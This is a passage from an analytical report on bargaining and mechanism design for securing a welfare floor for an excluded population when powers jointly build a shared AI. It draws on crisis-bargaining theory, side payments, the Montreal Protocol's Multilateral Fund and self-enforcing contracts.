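$$f-n=\frac{1-G(f)}{g(f)},$$

where $g$ is the probability density of the principal's tolerance. Fearon derives the same rule for the state deciding how much territory to seize.

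If the tolerance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then $G(f)=f/100$ and the rule gives

$$f=\frac{100+n}{2}$$

for any no-deal welfare between −100 and 100. A negative figure means that C would end up worse off than some baseline, such as its present condition.

| C's no-deal welfare | Best floor | Chance of breakdown | C's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60% | 36 |
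| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| −40 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| −100 | 0 | none | 0 |

The worse a race would be for C, the less its advocate can safely demand. If a race would leave C with a payoff of −100, the advocate does best to demand nothing, although the principal would probably have accepted a substantial floor. The people with most to fear from a race therefore get the weakest protection. A principal also gains by threatening C, since each extra unit of harm it can credibly threaten to inflict after a breakdown lowers the advocate's best demand by half a unit.

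A danger that threatens the principal too has a different effect. If a race became 40 units worse for both C and the principal, C's no-deal welfare would fall from 0 to −40, but the principal's tolerance would now lie between 40 and 140. The best floor would still be 50, and the chance of breakdown would fall from 50% to 10%.

With two principals, the advocate should set a lower floor because either can refuse. If each independently has a tolerance between 0 and 100 for the same floor, and C's no-deal welfare is 0, the best floor falls from 50 with one principal to 33 with two. If C's no-deal welfare is −40, it falls from 30 to just under 7.

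These results assume that the advocate names one floor and sticks to it. If the principal expected the advocate to lower the floor after a refusal, it would have a reason to refuse. Yet a longer negotiation wouldn't necessarily help the advocate. In Fey and Kenkel's model (*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, 2019), a state that doesn't know its rival's strength can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, however many rounds of talks it could hold. They also found no significant link between ultimatums and war in real international crises. This fits their theory but supports it only weakly, since the lack of a correlation can have many causes.

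### Evidence that words can't provide

If the advocate knew the principal's exact tolerance, it could ask for the most the principal would accept. With a no-deal welfare of 0, C would then get 50 on average instead of 25. Partial knowledge can be nearly as good. If inspectors established that the tolerance was between 40 and 60, the advocate would do best to ask for 40, which the principal would certainly accept.

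Chips, data centres and power supplies are the easiest things to check. They give some idea of how a principal would fare in a race, but they don't show how good its unreleased models are, how efficiently it trains them, or how much risk its leaders would take. Tests of its best models would reveal more. A refusal to allow them might be a sign of weakness, since a strong principal should welcome them, but the Japanese case suggests that a strong principal may also refuse in order to protect a secret.

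A trusted intermediary could inspect the models and report only a conclusion. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites work by Hörner and colleagues showing that a mediator who communicates cleverly with both sides can sometimes achieve as much as an arbitrator. The intermediary would still have to protect each government's secrets from the others' spying.

A principal can also show that it is willing to walk away by taking an action that would hurt it too much if it were bluffing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would damage leaders politically if they backed down. He warns that such signals may increase the risk of war, because the informative ones are often those only a state ready to fight would dare to send.

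A principal might build a huge data centre or promise its voters a national AI system. Either would make its threat to leave more believable, but would also make it more willing to leave, because a finished data centre increases what it can get alone and a public promise makes signing politically damaging. C's advocate would therefore learn the principal's tolerance from these actions only after they had lowered it.

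### Letting principals choose from a menu

Shops learn about their customers by offering several versions of a product and seeing which one each customer buys. C's advocate could learn about the principal in the same way, by offering several packages that each combine a floor with something the principal might want.

Suppose the principal is a government that would get 60 units before contributing to the floor and could get 40 by walking away, so it can give up to 20. It may also want a veto over military uses of the AI. A worried government would value the veto at 15 units and an unworried one at 2, but the advocate doesn't know which kind it faces. The advocate therefore offers a choice between a floor of 20 without the veto and a floor of 30 with it.

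| Package | Worth to the worried government | Worth to the unworried government |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 20, no veto | 40 | 40 |
| Floor of 30, with veto | 45 | 32 |

The worried government chooses the higher floor, and the unworried one chooses the lower floor. If the two kinds are equally likely, C gets 25 on average, and neither kind refuses. The best single package that both would accept is a floor of 22 with the veto.

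The menu works because the two governments want different things from an agreement. It fails if they differ only in what they could get without one. Suppose that neither kind of principal cares about the veto, and that the weaker kind could get 30 units by walking away and the stronger kind 50. The weaker kind would accept a floor of 30, and the stronger kind a floor of only 10. If the advocate offers both floors, both kinds choose 10. Any package generous enough for a principal with good alternatives is also the one that a principal with poor alternatives likes best.

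Fey and Kenkel's result holds because a state's hidden strength changes what it would get from a war but not how much it values a settlement. In any negotiation without chance events, every state that settles therefore gets the same terms, and the strongest ones fight. The advocate has to choose between a floor of 10, which everyone accepts, and a floor of 30, which the stronger kind refuses. If C's no-deal welfare is 0, the higher floor is better when the principal has more than a one-in-three chance of being the weaker kind. If C's no-deal welfare is −40, that chance must be above 71%.

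In many cases between these extremes, principals will hide both their tastes and their alternatives. Suppose the worried government could get 40 by walking away and the unworried one 50. To keep the unworried government, the advocate must offer a floor of 10 without the veto. That offer would be worth 50 to the worried government, so it will accept a floor of at most 25 with the veto, although it would have accepted 35 if that had been the only offer. Chang (2016) studied a seller facing a buyer who hides both how much they value the good and what they could get elsewhere. The seller's best procedure sometimes delays agreement, so a single immediate offer may no longer be best when principals hide both.

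Climate negotiators have a similar problem, since countries know more about themselves than others do and can't be forced to join. Martimort and Sand-Zantman, in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements*, find that a simple menu comes close to the best possible agreement. They warn that the menu may work badly if countries can't enforce the agreement or commit to it. C's advocate would face the same risk, because a principal could choose a package with a high floor to get the veto and later stop upholding the floor.

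### Bluffing and overconfidence

A principal that demands too much may be lying about its walk-away payoff or mistaken about it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers why charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate don't agree to divert offsetting parts of their spending to a cause they both support. He suggests that each may overestimate how effective its campaigning is, or may only want to appear confident.

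Insisting on a high floor for C works if A is bluffing about its walk-away payoff, but it can be disastrous if A sincerely overestimates that payoff. State A's walk-away payoff of 40 depends on a two-in-three chance of winning a race. If A thought its chance was five in six, it would expect 47.5. Suppose C's advocate insists on a floor of 30, which leaves 45 for A after B has received its 25. If A is only pretending to expect 47.5, it will sign at the deadline. If A believes that figure, it will walk out, even though 45 is more than the 40 it can actually expect.

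Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds of winning a war, so they can disagree only if some information is private. But he thinks leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated war may be the more important cause of disagreement in practice. If private information were the main cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revised their views of how willing an opponent was to fight. If he is right, even honest disclosure may not persuade an overconfident government to lower its demands.

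A bet might persuade A to sign when argument can't. Suppose A's chance of beating B on an agreed test of their next models is two in three, but A thinks it is five in six. B could offer to give A 6 units if A's model wins and take 12 from A if it loses. By A's estimate the bet is worth 3 units, which raises the value of signing from 45 to 48, so A accepts the floor of 30. By B's estimate the bet breaks even on average, and C's floor stays the same whichever model wins. If A were only pretending to be confident, it would expect no gain from the bet. Refusing would therefore suggest a bluff, though a cautious government might also refuse to avoid the risk.

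A third kind of principal refuses because it considers the terms unfair, even though it would gain by signing. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* found that AI agents trained on different ideas of fairness often failed to cooperate in simple games, and that agents that could switch between several ideas did better. But an agent that will accept many ideas of fairness is easier to exploit. If an advocate lowered C's floor whenever a principal called it unfair, other principals would soon call it unfair without believing it.

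## When side payments restore agreement

A floor can lead a principal to walk away for two reasons. One is a shortage, when the shared AI doesn't produce enough to meet the floor and also match what every principal could get by walking away. The other is a bad division, when there is enough for everyone but one principal's share is too small. A side payment is money, technology, access or influence given to a principal so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. It can correct a bad division, but it can't make up a shortage if it only moves resources from one principal to another.

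Either problem can arise in Forethought's race, where two cautious powers compete for 10,000 units. At 90–10 odds, the leader needs at least 3,981 units to sign, while the laggard needs only 2.5. Suppose they first set aside enough units to meet C's floor and then split the rest equally.

| Cost of the floor | Each power's equal share | What it takes to keep the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,000 | nothing |
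| 3,000 | 3,500 | a payment of at least 481 from the laggard |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | a payment of at least 1,981, which leaves the laggard 19 |
| 6,100 | 1,950 | no payment is large enough |

A floor that takes 3,000 units leaves 7,000 for the two powers, which need fewer than 4,000 between them to stay in the agreement. An equal split gives each power 3,500, so the leader, which needs 3,981, walks out. If the laggard gives the leader 481 units, the leader has its 3,981 and the laggard keeps 3,019. Side payments raise the largest possible floor from 2,038 units under an equal split to 6,016, the whole surplus.

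The algebra shows why the last row is hopeless. Let $x_i$ be principal $i$'s share after the floor and $t_i$ the payment it receives, which is negative if it pays. Each principal signs only if $x_i+t_i\ge c_i$, where $c_i$ is its certainty equivalent. Payments among principals add up to zero, so summing these conditions gives

$$\sum_i x_i\ge\sum_i c_i,$$

and the payments have dropped out. With a floor of 6,100, the left side is 3,900 and the right side is 3,984.

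The two powers could get the same result by agreeing on unequal shares from the start, but partners that regard themselves as equals may find that harder to accept. Some floors also impose losses that can't be divided. Suppose a ban on surveillance of C means a loss equivalent to 20 units for A and 5 for B. A would leave rather than lose more than 15, and B would leave rather than lose more than 20. B can't take on part of A's loss, but it can pay A 5 units to accept the ban.

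The laggard does better if the two powers cut C's floor than if it pays the leader. With the floor cut from 3,000 to 2,038, an equal split gives each power 3,981, and the leader signs without a payment. The laggard gets 962 units more than if it had paid, all at C's expense. Side payments therefore protect C only if the two powers can't lower the floor when they settle their own shares.

### Covering a shortage

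A floor of 6,100 is only 84 units out of reach. If an outsider to the bargain contributed those 84 units, the two powers could supply the other 6,016 and C would get the full floor. The outsider would have to be careful about how much it offered, because if it announced that it was willing to give 1,000, the powers could cut their own contribution to 5,100 and keep the difference.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds that could play this part. The funds would be set up through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, and would pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. Money spent on C's electricity or schools would reduce what A and B had to provide. But much of these institutions' money comes from governments that might be principals, and a contribution that A makes through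 a bank still costs A. Outsiders will also matter less once a shared AI produces most of the world's wealth, because they will own little of that wealth.

The principals can also cover a shortage themselves if one of them has something that the other values more. Suppose the laggard could let the leader's inspectors into its data centres. The loss of secrecy would cost the laggard the equivalent of 5 units, while the reassurance would be worth 100 to the leader. After paying for a floor of 6,100, the powers could give the leader 3,890 units plus the inspections and the laggard 10 units. The leader then has the equivalent of 3,990 and the laggard the equivalent of 5, so both sign. With outside contributions $E$ and a net gain $G$ from such exchanges, the condition for an agreement becomes

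$$\sum_i c_i+K(f)\le R+E+G.$$

### Paying the side that is ahead

In these examples, the weaker power makes side payments to the stronger one. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same remedy when a leading state won't join a treaty restricting AI. The lagging state could offer concessions until the leader found the treaty worth joining.

The side payment can be small. With the example values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning wants 1.08 times an equal share, while a laggard with a 20% chance would settle for 0.27 of one. The laggard can get the leader to agree by paying it 0.08 of a share. If each also gives a tenth of its share to C, the payment rises to 0.18, and the laggard still keeps 0.72.

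In an extension of their example, the two sides together need 1.35 of the 2 equal shares available to agree, whatever the odds. With side payments, a floor can therefore take up to 32.5% of the agreement's value, the same limit as when the two sides are evenly matched.

A payment can also persuade a leader to sign sooner. Suppose the odds are 90–10 and will soon move to either 95–5 or 85–15, with equal probability, and the two powers always divide the surplus equally. Leaving floors aside, the leader would get 6,989 units by signing now but values waiting at a guaranteed 7,141, so it stalls. The laggard would get 3,011 by signing now and values waiting at only 2,630. If the laggard pays the leader between 152 and 381 units, both prefer to sign now. As Forethought points out, the laggard can fund the payment from the surplus that delay would have destroyed.

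### What an AI project can pay with

Principals who build an AI together can pay each other in several ways besides money.

| Payment | What the giver loses | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of the AI's output | The same amount of output | It can stop future payments |
| Online access to the model | Computing time | Yes, at once |
| A copy of the model | Exclusive control | No |
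| Chips | Scarce hardware | Hardly, once they are abroad |
| Shared discoveries | Part of its lead | No, but it can stop sharing new ones |
| Influence over the AI's objective | Part of its control | Only by changing the project's rules |

Giving a state online access to a model, or a copy of it, comes closest to a side payment that takes little from the giver and benefits the receiver a lot, because software can serve a new user without depriving the old ones. A state that depends on online access has to trust the host not to cut it off. A state that holds a copy doesn't have that problem, but the host has to trust it not to leave the project and take the copy with it.

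*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers two ways for a joint project among allies to provide access to a shared model. Users could connect to the model directly, or a licensed organisation in each member state could receive it, adapt it and sell access at home. The second arrangement makes leaving more attractive. If B could get 30 units alone with a copy of the model, instead of 25 without one, a payment that had been just enough to keep B from leaving would be 5 units too small.

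Influence is the most dangerous form of side payment for C. Suppose A stays because B gives it more votes on what the AI should pursue. A may then use those votes to weaken the floor that the side payment was supposed to save. A side payment of influence is safe for C only if the principals cannot vote on the floor.

Research on sharing AI's benefits between countries covers many of the same payments. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources that go into AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds, for example through company equity or a global fund. They suggest that leading states could make access conditional on joining safety agreements. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit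 the spread of weapons. They also think an American government with a commanding lead might offer rivals limited benefits to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests.

Much of this work is about fairness rather than bargaining. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that AI's current course could exclude billions of people from its benefits. In this report's terms, model access given to C is part of C's floor because C couldn't have refused the deal, while the same access given to B to keep it in the project is a side payment. A programme advertised as benefiting everyone may direct most of its benefits to countries whose cooperation the leading states need, and so do little for those in C's position.

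Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading state might withdraw benefits after others had come to rely on them, or use them to force concessions. They add that sharing technology could narrow the gap between leader and laggard and tempt the laggard back into the race.

### Sharing discoveries with a rival

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when a leader could keep a laggard out of a race by sharing discoveries. Two states accumulate discoveries one at a time, and the first to pass an unknown threshold develops transformative AI. The winner then benefits in every later period and the loser suffers. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

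Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and accidents are rarer because only one state is testing anything new.

Whether both states keep the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, and the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both states keep the deal. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing, because it no longer fears the laggard enough. Lower stakes don't help, because when the loss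 is no larger than the gain, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap but the leader won't offer it.

A leader can sometimes get a laggard to stop racing by sharing discoveries when cash would fail. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten it, and then the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing before that point. The leader will expect that and stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start, so the deal fails. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works.

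They compare the deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to non-nuclear states. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 added promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers had reason to concede this because American intelligence had judged several of the objecting states capable of building a bomb within a decade.

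The evidence on whether this payment worked is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Countries with no interest in weapons may have been more willing to join, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

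In this model, the leader doesn't share its final discovery, and once it has transformative AI, it no longer needs the laggard's restraint. This is a problem for C because a welfare floor for C would have to hold after that point, when the leader no longer faces the threat that made it keep to the agreement.

### Paying countries to join a treaty

Environmental economists have studied similar payments since the early 1990s. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, asked whether the members of a small treaty could use their gains to pay outsiders to join. They found that such payments can enlarge the treaty, but only if some countries commit to staying in it.

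The FAO's example of ten identical countries shows the difficulty. Three countries sign a treaty and earn 4,600 each, while an outsider earns 6,200. A fourth member would raise each member's payoff to 5,600, so the original three could each pay it 250 to join. The newcomer would then have 6,350 and the others 5,350, and all four would be better off than before. But any of the original three could now get 6,200 by leaving, if the other members kept the treaty going. Unless the three have bound themselves to stay, paying the fourth country to join will lead one of them to leave.

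Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that if a group of countries leaves, the rest give up cooperation altogether. In their scheme, countries pool the cost of cutting pollution and divide it in proportion to how much each benefits. If cuts cost one country 30 and another 10, and the second gets three quarters of the benefit, the second should bear 30 of the total 40, so it pays 20 to the first. Chander and Tulkens prove that under this scheme no group of countries can gain by leaving.

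That response may not be believable when many members remain. In the FAO's example, a country that left a ten-country treaty would earn 32,600 if the other nine kept cooperating, compared with 20,000 as a member. The nine would each get 16,600 by continuing to cooperate and only 3,800 by stopping, so they would have good reason not to carry out the threat. This problem doesn't arise with only two principals, because B has nobody left to cooperate with once A leaves. Chander and Tulkens's assumption therefore suits a shared AI with two indispensable principals better than it suits a climate treaty.

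Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) finds that payments can greatly increase participation when some countries gain much more from cooperating than others. Identical countries would each rather receive a payment than make one, but a country that plainly has much more to gain can't easily pretend it needs to be paid to cooperate.

Side payments helped secure agreement on the ozone treaty. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help developing ones comply. India and China had refused to join without financial help, and both had joined by 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members and gave developing countries more time to comply, so the fund wasn't the only reason they joined.

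The fund's rules limit what a country can get by threatening to stay out. The fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying, such as replacing a factory's equipment. Contributions follow the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Developing and developed countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that approves projects. If the committee has to vote, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each group.

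Payments and compliance have gone together. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The fund now also helps countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries. That is less than $2 million per country, so the payments worked on a problem that was fairly cheap to solve. A state would want much more to give up a chance of dominating the world economy.

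The latest negotiations also show that payments can shrink after recipients have accepted their obligations. Governments decide every three years how much the fund will receive. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount so far, according to the research institute IISD. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest unspent funds.

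The Ozone Secretariat calls this sum adequate, and the large unspent balance suggests that a lack of money wasn't the only thing holding projects back. Developing countries also have some protection, because the treaty says their ability to comply depends on the promised help. A state that gave up its own AI project in return for payments would want a similar clause and some way to restart the project.

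### Payments that reward threats

A state that expects compensation for staying has a reason to make leaving look attractive. Suppose D spends 3 units on a data centre that would let it get 10 more units alone. If the other principals raise its share by 10 to keep it, D gains 7 without ever switching the data centre on. The highest feasible floor for C falls by 10. (Whether it is right to pay such a state at all is a separate question.)

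Something like this happened with HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, found that Russian factories produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

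The Multilateral Fund guards against this with cut-off dates. For HFCs, it won't pay to convert production capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in most developing countries, or after 1 January 2024 in the others. The principals of a shared AI could likewise base payments on the computing capacity each had before the talks became public. But AI changes faster than refrigeration, and if D really did become a serious rival after the cut-off, a payment based on its old capacity wouldn't keep it in the agreement.

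Payments can also encourage principals to sign last. For example, the three states that could produce 120 units together demand 90 between them, so a floor of 20 leaves 10 to spare. If each state waits for the other two to sign and then asks for all 10, their claims total 120, but only 100 remain after the floor. Forethought warns that any one party to a collective deal can hold out in this way, and that coordinating gets harder as the number of parties grows.

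Fixing the payment rule in advance gives principals less reason to hold out for better terms. The rule could require every principal to give up the same fraction of its gain from the agreement. Suppose A and B would gain 15 and 20 units without a floor. A floor of 32 takes about 91% of their combined gain, so A contributes 13.7 and B 18.3, and both still come out ahead. Under this rule, no principal does better by walking away as long as the floor is smaller than the combined gain. But applying the rule requires knowing each principal's walk-away payoff, which the principal has reason to exaggerate. A rule based on national income or computing capacity is harder to manipulate, though it may leave one principal worse off than if it had walked away.

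### Getting what was paid for

Even a well-chosen payment can fail if B pays it in full on the day of signing, because A can take the money and later stop honouring C's floor. Paying in instalments helps as long as the remaining payments are worth more to A than leaving. If A could gain 10 units by leaving and B owes it four instalments of 10, A no longer has an incentive to stay after the third. Instalments therefore work best when they have no final date.

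The Multilateral Fund makes many of its payments this way. Under its multi-year agreements, a country receives the next instalment only after independent verification that it has kept to its limits, and it loses money if it exceeds them. For a shared AI, B could pay A each year on evidence that C had received its floor, so A would lose income by neglecting C. An independent body would have to judge the evidence, since B could save money by claiming that C had not received its floor.

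Verification is hard even for gases that scientists can measure in the air. At the November 2026 meeting, governments discussed a persistent gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amounts scientists observe. They agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis. Air measurements can't detect a secret AI project, so payments for restraint in AI would depend heavily on inspections.

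### When no price is high enough

Some principals would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a guaranteed half. Tomasik describes such agents, who value each additional unit of resources more than the last, but thinks they are rare. If doubling a power's resources made it four times as well off, each side in Forethought's race would demand 7,071 of the 10,000 units at even odds. The two demands exceed the total even before any resources go to a floor, so no transfer between the sides can help.

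A principal may instead object to what the floor protects. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred often makes them less willing to compromise, and that researchers have found this even with a modern issue like Iran's nuclear programme. If A refuses on religious grounds to let C worship freely, it may take an offer of 500 units as an insult.

According to Tomasik, people are more willing to give up one sacred value in exchange for another. B might therefore have a better chance of winning A's agreement by recognising A's claim to a holy site, or by apologising for an old war, than by raising its offer. If B has nothing of that kind to give, the remaining options are to build the AI without A or to change the welfare floor.

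## Floors that rise over time

A principal that refuses a floor today may accept the same floor if it starts later. A phased floor begins low, or at nothing, and rises to its full level on a schedule. A principal that cares more about the near future than the distant future loses less under a phased floor than under a full floor from the start. It is harder to tell whether the principal will still be in the agreement when the floor rises.

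### How much a delay saves

Economists describe impatience with a discount factor. If a principal's discount factor is 0.95 a year, a unit it receives next year is worth 0.95 of a unit today, and a unit in eight years is worth 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 0.66.

Suppose the shared AI would give A 100 units a year without a floor, and A could get the equivalent of 80 a year by leaving. A will therefore give up at most 20 units a year. The full floor would take 30 units a year from A, so A refuses it if it starts today. But A accepts the same floor if it starts after eight years, because the loss is then equivalent in present value to giving up 19.9 units every year from today (30 × 0.663).

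More generally, let $c$ be the yearly cost of the full floor, $b$ the permanent yearly cost that the principal would accept, and $\delta$ its discount factor. The shortest sufficient delay is

$$T=\frac{\ln(c/b)}{\ln(1/\delta)},$$

rounded up to a whole year. The table applies this to A's case. Its last column assumes that one in a hundred of C's people dies each year.

| Discount factor | Delay needed | C's present population that dies before the floor starts |
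|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 years | 4% |
| 0.95 | 8 years | 8% |
| 0.98 | 21 years | 19% |
| 0.99 | 41 years | 34% |
| 0.999 | 406 years | 98% |

Delaying a higher floor does little to keep a patient principal from walking away. A government facing an election may discount the future heavily, but a principal that hopes to settle other star systems has to plan for centuries. No delay short enough for C's people to live through would change its decision.

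Economic growth can have the same effect as patience if the floor is a share of output. If A's share grows by 5% a year and A values every unit equally, the later years are worth nearly as much as the early ones, and the delay needed rises from eight years to more than 160. A principal with logarithmic utility minds losing 30% equally whether it is rich or poor, so growth makes no difference to it and a ten-year delay is enough.

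Population C gets nothing from A for the first eight years, 240 units less than a full floor would have given it. But A would never have agreed to a full floor from the start, so a better comparison is a floor of 20 that starts immediately, which A would also accept. If every year counts equally, the delayed floor takes 24 years to catch up. If C discounts the future exactly as A does, the two floors are worth the same to it. C gains from the delay only if it is more patient than A, which is unlikely if its people are short of food. Delay makes more sense for protections that will matter mainly in the future, such as a claim on resources that nobody can reach yet.

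A mixed schedule would give C something at once. If the floor starts at 10 units, A will accept a rise to 30 after 14 years.

### Signing and then leaving

A will sign the eight-year schedule, but it has no reason to keep to it once the floor starts, because it would then get 70 units a year by staying and 80 by leaving. A does best by taking its 100 units a year for eight years and then leaving. If it does, C never gets its floor.

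A phased floor has to satisfy the participation constraint at every date, as well as on the day of signing. Let $x_s$ be the principal's share in year $s$ before the floor, $g_s$ its contribution to the floor in that year, and $d_t$ the present value of leaving in year $t$. The principal stays only if, in every year $t$,

$$\sum_{s\ge t}\delta^{\,s-t}(x_s-g_s)\;\ge\;d_t.$$

A's schedule meets this condition in the first year but not in the ninth. A longer grace period wouldn't help, because A would face the same choice between 70 and 80 whenever the floor began. A principal that plans to leave will agree to a floor of any height if it starts late enough, so C's advocates should be suspicious of a principal that readily agrees to a steep schedule.

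The condition can hold if something changes during the grace period. If A closes its own AI programme and would need years to rebuild it, leaving might be worth only 65 units by the time the floor starts, and A would stay for 70. If the shared AI becomes more productive, A's share before the floor might grow to 120, leaving A with 90 once the floor starts. But the grace period can also make leaving more attractive, because A's engineers might learn enough from the joint project to build a strong rival, in which case A would leave even sooner.

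### Waiting while the race goes on

If the principals keep their own AI projects, the grace period will probably make leaving more attractive. Forethought proves a version of this for its two cautious powers. If both sides reason well, neither can expect the odds to drift in a known direction, since it would already have adjusted its estimate. The chance $p$ that one side wins may be higher or lower tomorrow, but on average it stays where it is. The surplus from a deal is

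$$S(p)=10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}.$$

Plotted against $p$, the surplus forms an arch that peaks at even odds. A step away from the peak lowers the surplus more than an equal step toward it raises it, so the surplus falls on average whenever the odds move.

Forethought doesn't apply this to floors, but it bears directly on a floor that starts later. Suppose the powers sign when their odds of winning are even, promise C a floor of 3,000 units at a later date, and agree to split the rest equally. If the odds keep shifting, the leader will walk out once its chance of winning passes 89%. If the powers can adjust their shares in the leader's favour, the agreement lasts until that chance reaches about 96%. Once one side has won, it no longer needs anyone's consent, so C depends on the winner's goodwill or on an enforcer strong enough to oppose the winner.

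A shared AI could prevent this by ending the race. If A and B actually give up their separate projects, the odds stop changing, and a floor that both could accept at signing may still be acceptable later. The argument is therefore strongest against a phased floor whose signatories keep rival projects in reserve, and against a promise to negotiate C's floor once the AI is running.

Another reason to settle the terms early is that a state that may lose the race has a selfish interest in protections for losers. Forethought compares deals made under this uncertainty to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", where people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. The uncertainty doesn't help C if the floor covers only C, because A and B already know that they aren't C. But they might support a floor that covers everyone who lacks control over the AI, including a principal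 that later loses its influence.

### When the AI settles bets

Even without a race, an efficient agreement can turn against one of the parties that signed it. Critch proved that if two principals hold different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal joint policy must give more weight over time to the interests of whichever one predicts events better. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the starting weights, then after a series of observations $h$ the AI acts as though the weights were

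$$w_A\,P_A(h)\quad\text{and}\quad w_B\,P_B(h),$$

where $P_A(h)$ and $P_B(h)$ are the probabilities that A and B had assigned to those observations. If the two always agree about probabilities, the balance between them never changes.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights can't do this, since it will either always split the cake or always give it all to the same person. But if the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing. If he could get 15 by walking away, he would have signed beforehand but would now want to leave.

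The parties' weights can shift a lot before a delayed floor begins. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and each year A had put a 60% chance on what actually happens and B a 40% chance. After eight years, A's weight is about 26 times B's. If both have logarithmic utility, B's share of the principals' resources has fallen from half to less than 4%. If the floor started then, B would have to contribute to it when B has the most reason to leave.

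The principals could limit this by capping their bets so that neither can fall below its walk-away payoff at any date. Each would expect to gain a little less, judging by its own beliefs, but the agreement would be more likely to last. They could also share information before signing, since smaller disagreements produce smaller shifts. Critch and Russell leave modeling principals that keep some control over the AI after they build it to future work. Principals would need that control to act on a change of mind.

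### Agreements that nobody enforces

Economists have studied how terms should change over time when no court can enforce them, and their main finding is discouraging for rising floors. Ray (2002), *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers agreements in which one party keeps its word within each period and the other can break it. Ray proves that every efficient agreement of this kind becomes, after a finite time, the one that is best for the party able to break its word. The initial balance of bargaining power affects only how long that takes.

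A loan shows why. Each year a lender advances money to a borrower, who can either repay or keep everything and lose access to future loans. The borrower repays only if future loans are valuable enough, so by promising generous terms later, the lender can safely lend more now. Loans therefore start small, and at first the borrower hands over everything it earns. The loans then grow to a steady size, at which the lender breaks even and the borrower keeps the whole surplus.

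Thomas and Worrall (2018), in *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*, call this kind of promise a "growing carrot". They extend the result to two partners who each invest and could each seize some of what the other produces, which is closer to the position of A and B. If one partner starts with a small share, the other must hold back its investment, because too much output would tempt the first partner to seize it. As the first partner's share grows, the other can safely invest more, and the joint surplus rises until it is as large as the partners can sustain.

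A phased floor instead gives A its best years first and its worst years last, so A has less reason to stay as its obligations grow. Ray also conjectures that when only some members of a larger group can break the agreement, it eventually becomes efficient for those members alone. If that is right, an agreement that A and B can break but C can't will tend to give less weight to C's interests over time.

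The theory suggests asking for protection early. A floor of 30 units a year that lasts 21 years and then ends would cost A about the same at signing as one that starts after eight years and never ends. But with the early floor, A would have no reason to leave later, because its remaining burden shrinks every year. If C could invest at about 5% a year, it could spend 20 units a year, save the other 10, and live on about 19 a year after the payments stopped. C would need to keep its savings where A and B couldn't reach them.

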